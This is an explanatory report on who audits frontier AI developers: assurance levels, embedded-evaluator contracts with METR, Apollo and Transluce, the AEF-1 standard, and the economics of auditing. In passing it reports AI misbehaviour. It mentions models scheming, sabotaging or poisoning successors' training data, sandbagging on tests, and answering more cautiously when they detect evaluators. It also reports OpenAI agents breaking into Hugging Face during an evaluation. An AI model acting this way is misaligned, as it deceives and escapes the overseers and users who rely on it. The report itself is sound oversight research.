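# Who should audit AI companies? The missing auditing industry and the case for an industry consortium

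## What is an AI audit, and what does an auditing industry need?

In an AI audit, an outside body examines whether a company's claims about its AI systems are true and whether the company meets stated standards. The auditor works partly from non-public information, such as internal test results, unreleased versions of a model, records of release decisions and interviews with staff. The companies in question are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Similar outside checks are ordinary in other industries, where accounting firms check the books of listed companies and independent laboratories test consumer goods.

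Governments and companies have started to ask for the same in AI. A European Union code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, credits three US states with laying the groundwork and likens AI auditors to accounting firms. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan reported in *White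 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). People use the word "audit" for very different jobs, so it isn't obvious what such an auditor would do.

### One claim, several kinds of review

Suppose a developer claims that its new model's safeguards block any meaningful help with making biological weapons. Many people could investigate that claim, and they would learn different things.

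*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) came out alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent safety audits. The paper defines an assessment as any attempt, however casual, to find out the properties of an AI system or its developer. For example, a journalist who spends an afternoon asking the public chatbot about anthrax has made an assessment.

An evaluation measures something about a model, such as how many of a thousand requests for help with dangerous pathogens it refuses. The measurement is only as good as the questions. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, raises the concern that a test about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

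Verification means confirming one specific claim. Here the verifier might confirm that the company ran the tests it describes and got the numbers it published, or that the filter it tested is the one running in the product. A company with a weak test would still pass if its records were honest.

An audit uses both evaluation and verification, and it covers the company as well as the model. In the weapons case, even if the flagship chatbot refuses 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, the developer may also run a preview version with looser filters for business partners. An engineer may relax a threshold next month. A user may split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several chats. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it with no filters at all. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for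 treating a correct finding about one part as a finding about the whole. Avoiding this error is their main reason for auditing companies rather than single models, and it seems a good one. The public wants to know whether anyone can get help with a weapon from the company's technology, which can't be determined from one product's score.

Not everyone uses the words this way, so two people who both favour "audits" may want quite different things. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the technical examination and "assurance" for that examination combined with a review of processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying.

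It also matters who conducts the audit. In a first-party review, the developer's own staff test the safeguards. They have the deepest access, but their employer has a product to release. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, in part because organisations do them in different ways and rarely share the results. In a second-party review, the tester has a stake in the deal, such as a hospital group or ministry considering buying the model. That buyer learns whether the safeguards are good enough for its own use, with whatever access the seller grants, and the next buyer has to repeat the work. A third-party reviewer has no stake in either side and can report to everyone at once.

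However, not every third party that assesses an AI company is an auditor. The Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs that outside assessors do for its members. They may check the developer's own work, by rerunning tests with the same prompts and scoring, by asking whether the tests measure the right thing, or by checking whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe. They may bring their own methods and try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Or they may provide expertise that the company lacks. A biologist who designs a test for the company, for example, is a third party but not an auditor, because the work doesn't involve checking the company's claims.

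In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Testing a company's safeguards by attacking them generates facts. Deciding whether all the available facts justify the company's claim is analysis, and it takes different skills. Buck finds it odd that papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, don't separate the two, and doubts that one organisation should do both. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, so the two positions may be closer than they look. Buck also points out that when an auditor reaches a public conclusion from private facts, readers cannot check the reasoning and have to trust the auditor. This problem is harder to resolve, because some facts, such as trade secrets or instructions for making weapons, have to stay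 private. The choice of auditor therefore matters much more than the choice of who runs a published benchmark.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much a reader should trust an audit depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence in an audit's findings, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A high grade can accompany an unfavorable finding, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

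| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible? (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Black-box access (questions in, answers out) to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | Yes, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Grey-box access (a partial view inside key systems), sample logs, records of incidents and decisions, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment in confidentiality protocols and standard methods |
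| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access (everything, weights included) to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way of evading the checks or an unknown break in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

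The levels differ in how thoroughly an auditor would check the weapons claim. An AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no reliable help with a biological weapon. Standard tests would expose an obvious flaw in the safeguards, but probably not an ability that only a skilled and patient attacker can draw out. An AAL-2 auditor would remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and check that the tested model is the one customers get. That should catch cherry-picked results and a safety policy that staff ignore, but it could still miss an undisclosed version of the model. An AAL-3 auditor would also track the company's use of computing power, so that a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in the figures. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where the reader of the audit may be a rival government that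 expects cheating.

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Below AAL-3, auditors can find error and carelessness but are unlikely to find fraud. An auditing industry that started with the methods of January 2026 could therefore tell the public whether a broadly honest company was mistaken about its own work, but not whether the company was honest. Such audits would still be useful, as long as nobody claimed they could rule out fraud. Financial auditors have long struggled with a public that believes their audits do.

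Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At the time of writing, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, so the dates in the table are best read as conditional hopes. Cost also rises with each level, from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million a year.

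Audit findings also go out of date, because developers change their models and filters often. An audit of last month's filter may be worthless today. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes matching the checks to the pace of change, with a review of governance every six or twelve months, a new review after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. A certificate would state the conditions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold.

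### The parts of an auditing industry

One good audit needs a willing company and a capable team, but a steady supply of audits that outsiders can rely on needs much more. Financial auditing is a convenient guide to those additional requirements.

- Demand that pays. US law makes listed companies buy an audit every year. For AI the demand could come from a statute, from insurers and investors, or from government departments that refuse to buy unaudited systems. Customers alone won't reach every developer, since some sell little or nothing to outsiders.
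- Competent auditors. The weapons claim calls for a biologist, someone good at breaking safeguards, a security specialist, and someone who can work out how a company really takes its decisions. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found few outside organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments.
- Criteria to audit against. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue. Nobody has settled how much help with a weapon is "meaningful", or how many successful attacks in a thousand would refute the claim. Existing laws mostly ask developers to have a safety policy, with few demands on what goes into it, so an auditor often has little to hold a company to except its own wording.
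- Access rights. If a company withholds records from the auditor of its accounts, the auditor can decline to give a clean opinion, and investors notice. AI evaluators mostly depend on one-off confidential contracts whose terms the developer can shape.
- A funding rule. Accounting runs on the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Rules in that field commonly treat a client who provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. A specialist AI auditor with only a handful of possible clients would find that limit hard to respect.
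- Accreditation, meaning formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent, which the accrediting body can withdraw.
- Supervision of the auditors. In the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and punishes bad work. AI has no counterpart with that authority.
- Liability rules. An auditor who misses something may face claims out of all proportion to the fee, and one who reports something may face a lawsuit from the company. Either fear could drive auditors away from the riskiest systems. Too much legal protection has its own cost, because then neither the developer nor the auditor may answer for the harm.

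These parts depend on one another. An accrediting body cannot examine candidates without criteria, and few people will train for a profession without customers. A legislature could create customers quickly by making audits compulsory, but Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than competent auditors can supply encourages corner-cutting. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the wider field of AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, which is roughly what one would expect when several interdependent parts are missing.

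### The auditing mandate

Somebody must have the authority to put these parts in place. This authority, the auditing mandate, consists of three powers: to set audit standards, to commission audits or carry them out, and to approve and discipline auditors. One body can hold all three, or they can be divided among several. For US listed companies, private firms carry out the audits, while the PCAOB sets auditing standards and registers, inspects and disciplines the firms.

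An auditor's mandate can come from a contract with the developer, which sets out what the auditor may examine and publish. Such a contract is quick to arrange and easy to end, since the developer can choose not to renew it. The White House pledge of December 2026 puts political pressure behind these contracts, but it is still only a promise.

It can also come from membership. Companies join a body and accept its rules and penalties, the heaviest of which is usually expulsion. How much expulsion hurts a company depends on what it loses by leaving.

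It can also come from statute, which binds even companies that don't volunteer. Verma and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to judge whether certain high-risk AI systems comply with the law before they go on sale. A statute can give auditors a legal right to access. But statutes take time to pass, and each legislature can compel only the companies within its jurisdiction.

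Proposals for AI differ in which of these sources they use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists designs including a market of private verifiers, a single semi-independent testing body, government approval before release, and assessors who sit inside the companies. Much of the argument concerns three kinds of private body that are easy to confuse.

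An industry consortium is an organization that companies in the same industry set up and fund to do work that none of them does alone. Its authority comes from its members' agreement. In the weapons case, the members might agree on a common test and share the cost of hiring outsiders to run it. A company that failed would face whatever consequences the members had agreed on beforehand.

A self-regulatory organisation makes rules for its members and enforces them, often with a government agency overseeing it. US examples are FINRA, for securities firms, and NERC, for the electricity grid. Such a body for AI could write a rule on weapons safeguards and fine a member that broke it, and the agency could step in if the rule was too weak. A consortium can become a self-regulatory organisation if it gains the power to enforce its rules, and that power is more secure if a legislature backs it.

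An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether developers meet safety goals. Developers do not own it or belong to it. The government might set a goal, such as a limit on the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, and let the verifier decide how to test whether developers meet it. A verifier that was too lenient with its clients could lose its licence.

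Brundage and colleagues also use "consortium" to mean a group of audit organisations that share a single audit with no lead auditor. This arrangement does not involve a joint body of AI companies.

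## Who audits frontier AI today, and how much can they see?

A few small nonprofits and young companies do most of the outside examination of frontier AI developers, and each negotiates its own contract with the company it examines. Brundage and colleagues reviewed this work in December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. The system cards that developers publish with new models sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Most tests covered a model at a single point in time, and few people looked at how the company made its decisions. Over the next year, a few evaluators got much deeper access, though the companies still set most of the terms.

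### A small field

In January 2026 the field had a few hundred full-time specialists, on a rough estimate that counts the staff of government testing institutes. The private organisations closest to the frontier developers include:

- METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which tests what AI agents can do on their own and reviews companies' assessments of their own risks. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments.
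- Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.
- Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and builds software for analysing what AI agents have done.
- SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks and is one of Anthropic's evaluators.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.
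- AVERI, whose contribution so far is mostly research and advocacy. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, according to Fortune.

The teams that go into the companies are tiny. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team should have every role that the development team has, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Two and a half people can't come close to that at a company the size of Anthropic, but they can try to answer one well-chosen question,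 as METR did.

Donations pay for much of the nonprofits' work. METR took no fee from Anthropic for those eleven weeks, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for a pilot that starts in December 2026, though both AI companies supply free computing. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the evaluators still have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between the evaluators and the industry.

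Bigger commercial firms from consulting, accounting and insurance are entering AI auditing. Anthropic has taken on the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Schellman, a US firm that checks companies' security and compliance, certified Anthropic in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The large accounting firms have been preparing AI assurance services. The AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, has a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that combines standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. Brundage and colleagues cite AIUC's proposed standard as a way for insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models.

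These firms could add staff much faster than a research nonprofit, but so far they have mostly sold certification under management standards. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling risk, but a company with good procedures can still misjudge what its newest model can do.

An earlier count, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. It also drew on 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviews with ten leaders in the field. The catalogue's size can't be compared directly with that of the 2026 field, because it included anyone whose work bore on algorithmic audits, at a time when the main worry was unfair treatment by systems already in use, such as hiring software.

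Costanza-Chock and her co-authors wanted compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the key findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors. Frontier AI still has no authoritative accreditation for auditors. What auditors need to examine has changed more since 2022. Outsiders could test a commercial face-recognition product with a set of photographs, but they can't test a model that runs only on its developer's own computers unless the developer gives them access. Frontier auditors therefore depend on the companies far more than their predecessors did.

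### Getting inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, and proposed that companies embed outside evaluators to verify the slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to embed evaluators too. A month later Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that evaluators would see the safety information the company couldn't publish, and would report their evidence and conclusions.

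OpenAI followed on 16 November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the fullest public accounts of the terms. The table compares those terms with METR's for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, as described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

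| Evaluator and company | Time | What the evaluator sees | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks, August to October 2026 | Internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures, staff surveys, about 15 interviews | Anthropic may redact anything non-public; METR may reveal that it did, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | In the first stage, selected released and unreleased models, copies saved during training, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
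| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to date. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample saved copies of the model and choose its own priorities within that run, which is far more access than a public chat window gives. Goodfire's role is harder to call an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It supplies expertise without checking the company's claims, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

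Access to training records matters partly because testing a finished model has become less reliable. Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The models answered users who appeared to be from AI labs somewhat more cautiously, though the average effect was small. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. An evaluator who sees only the answers could easily miss this.

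But the companies keep a good deal of control. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who comes in and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce can see more. Transluce may publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, so the public could learn of a refusal. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Altman had promised employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, but he is glad to see credible evaluators doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. That seems about right for a first phase, as long as a second one follows. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are still open.

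Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Apollo can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of misremembered casual remarks, but it also keeps anything damaging an engineer tells Apollo from the public until OpenAI attests to it or Apollo finds other proof.

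The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in these contracts. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, and Transluce will have access to at least one such model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get Transluce's complete findings, but the public will see only those about models already on the market.

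### METR's reviews

METR's work on Anthropic is the best example of what an evaluator does with privileged access. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it had done in them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

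For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then followed up in writing and in interviews. For instance, METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain private.

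Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, and Anthropic had fixed many of the rest. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing them out in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not catch this. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low. It also compared the redacted and unredacted reports and judged the fairly small redactions reasonable.

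Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

METR (2026) was harsher the following May about a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of METR's own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

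That would be strange in accounting, where an auditor who finds a company's records inadequate doesn't approve them just because the company is probably solvent. But METR published both parts of its judgement, and readers learn more from that than from a pass or a fail.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. In August, METR conducted a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. This required METR to reconstruct an event rather than judge a company's forecast. Such investigations can show the public what went wrong, but only after the harm is done.

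METR's biggest test so far came on 5 November 2026, when it published two pieces on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's August report. Anthropic had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

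METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No reader of the public report could have worked that out, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the private version. But METR's verdict came out nearly four months after the date it applied to.

In the second piece, its own assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance explained about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also lacked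 unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Most of the eleven weeks came before the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in mid-October.

Anthropic let METR state its top-level conclusions freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. This concern has some merit, since a safety audit shouldn't teach other developers how to speed up AI research. But a company would also want such redactions for purely commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to them.

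METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that important evidence was withheld, but they can't weigh it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same documents might have reached a different number.

### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

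Evaluators have started to agree among themselves on which terms to accept. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* dates the forum's first standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation and comes with a checklist for evaluators to fill in, so readers can see the conditions they worked under.

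AEF-1 covers how evaluators work but doesn't define what would count as safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

The clauses on independence have drawn the most detailed criticism, from Bak-Coleman. They work as follows.

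Section 2.2 prohibits the company under evaluation from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that the clause leaves out competitors, so a rival that would benefit from a bad result could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. Medical practice is stricter. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology treat ties to a competing product's maker as relevant, and members of their guideline panels with such ties can discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

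Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Item 3 of its specific questions covers equity, including stakes that a competitor holds in the evaluator. This could matter for Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

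Item 5 of the same section asks whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from it. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that the checklist for METR's November assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" for simultaneous employment while one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

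He also objects to how AEF-1 handles ties to family, friends and donors. In his invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluator with money from their father's charity, and then assesses the sister's company while she offers him a job. The checklist has no specific prompt that would reveal any of this. AEF-1 can also do little about an evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

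Some of this is less damning than it sounds. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own published disclosures, so METR told readers more than item 5 calls for. The general rule in section 2.4 arguably covers most of his cases. A ban on recent employees would also deprive evaluators of some of their best staff, because the field has only a few hundred people and many of them learned their trade at the companies. The forum should still add a question about the past four years and any pending offers, which would take almost no effort.

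By September 2026, METR, Transluce and SecureBio had begun to use AEF-1, and the AI Evaluator Forum had turned to embedded evaluation. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum's open letter, sets out five conditions. It has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the 2022 field scan. The autumn's contracts meet the five conditions unevenly.

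The first is that evaluators be independent and keep full editorial control. Companies may not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Transluce has editorial control of its OpenAI report, subject to OpenAI's restrictions. The second is that each company embed several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI, with four assessors, partly does this.

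The third condition is transparency. The letter gives companies a limited time to make redactions, and allows them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment is broader, and OpenAI's blanket ban on results about internal-only models seems incompatible with the condition. The fifth condition is access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, which Transluce says it doesn't have.

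The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, along with funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Transluce has some recourse because it can take a dispute with OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. But both are part of OpenAI, and the letter doesn't state who would provide the funding.

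## Why has an auditing industry not grown on its own?

Evaluators have begun to agree on decent terms for their work, but there are still only a few hundred of them. That is a little surprising, because frontier developers have plenty of money, governments keep asking for audits, and accountants have built an enormous business on checking other companies' claims. AI auditing is young, which explains part of the shortage, but new firms are also discouraged from entering by several obstacles, most of which won't go away with time.

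### Nobody has to buy an audit

A developer that orders an audit pays the auditor, gives up staff time and risks an embarrassing finding. Much of the benefit goes to the public, which is safer, and to competitors, because an accident at one company can damage the whole industry's reputation. Developers may therefore buy fewer audits than they would all like to see. Brundage and colleagues add that when only some developers take part, the careful ones bear the cost while the others make similar safety claims more cheaply.

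Participation has been patchy. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind also used them but published less about it. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

Customers sometimes create demand for audits that the law doesn't require. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, which makes sense if shoppers avoid products without a trusted mark. In the 1920s, leaders of the US aviation industry campaigned for federal safety standards because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their full commercial potential without them. AI developers have felt less of this pressure because people have readily adopted unaudited chatbots. In other industries, the pressure has often come after a disaster. The US began requiring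 drug makers to get approval before selling a new medicine only after Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Insurers could also create demand for audits by charging unaudited companies more. But some insurers have started to exclude harm from AI altogether, because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and hard to estimate. To estimate the risks better, insurers would need the kind of data that audits produce.

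### There is no standard job to sell

A developer that does want an audit has to work out what to ask for. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators assume different threats, score results differently and often don't state what counts as a pass. Firms can't easily compete for the same job when each would run a different audit, and nobody can compare the results afterwards. Every audit becomes a custom research project, so auditing firms have to hire researchers. Accounting firms can train large numbers of juniors instead because most of their audits follow the same steps.

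Developers' own promises are not much help as audit criteria. Their safety policies often set a very high bar for what counts as an unacceptable risk, and their claims about how well their safeguards work tend to be vague.

Audit criteria are also harder to write for AI than for accounting. Standards bodies usually take years to revise a standard, while AI systems can change substantially within months. A detailed rulebook could be out of date before auditors have learned to use it, and developers might learn to pass its tests without becoming safer. Very general rules would last longer, but they would let a developer choose the auditor who interprets them most favorably.

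### Access depends on the client

The contracts of autumn 2026 show how much control developers keep over what evaluators see. That control also makes auditing a poor business to enter. A new firm needs access to a developer's systems to prove its worth, but developers have little reason to let in an unproven firm. Even an established evaluator may spend heavily on tools for examining one company's models and then not be invited back.

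Evaluators have also had to work under poor practical conditions. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely saw an unreleased model more than a few weeks before launch. Some developers changed a model in the middle of testing, which made the earlier results useless, or swapped in a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. Developers also often refused to promise that they wouldn't train on an evaluator's test questions. This is a serious commercial problem, because a private set of good questions may be the most valuable thing an evaluator owns, and a good score means little once a model has trained on them.

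### Few experts, and many of them own shares

METR had somewhere between 21 and 50 staff at the start of 2026, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, was larger than the two combined. Conventional computer security has plenty of auditors, and some leading developers already hire them. They can check who has the passwords to a server, but far fewer people can judge whether a developer has protected its model weights well enough, or whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

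Many of the people who can do this work hold shares in frontier developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditing firms that exclude shareholders may not find enough qualified people, but if they include them, the auditors profit when the company they audit does well. Selling the shares would solve the problem, but former employees often can't sell at short notice while a company remains private.

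As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. This seems reasonable, although lead auditors may then have less inside knowledge than the people they supervise. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

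### Six clients are too few

A specialist AI auditor is far from meeting accounting's limits on the share of fees that can come from a single client. If all its clients paid the same amount, the auditor would need at least seven for each to supply no more than 15 per cent of its fees, and at least ten to meet a 10 per cent limit.

Six companies signed the White House pledge of December 2026. Even if one auditor had all six as clients and charged them equal fees, each would supply 16.7 per cent of the auditor's income from fees, which exceeds the looser of the two limits. That auditor would also have no competitors. If three auditors had two clients each, again with equal fees, each client would supply half of its auditor's fees. With unequal fees, an auditor's largest client would supply a greater share than in these examples.

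An auditor could stay within the limit by doing other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing AI companies that are not at the frontier, or setting a higher limit for this field. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A developer that bought four a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million, so its auditor would need total fees of at least $8 million to $16 million to keep that client's share within 15 per cent. Large accounting firms already earn far more than that, but new specialist firms don't, so a strict independence rule would favour the accounting firms even though they know less about AI.

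By the same estimate, the whole market would be small. Six companies with four AAL-1 audits a year make 24 audits, which would cost $7.2 million to $14.4 million. AVERI's planned budget of $13 million for 14 people over two years works out to about $464,000 per person per year, presumably including overheads. At that rate, all 24 audits would support 16 to 31 people. If each person cost only $300,000, they would support 24 to 48.

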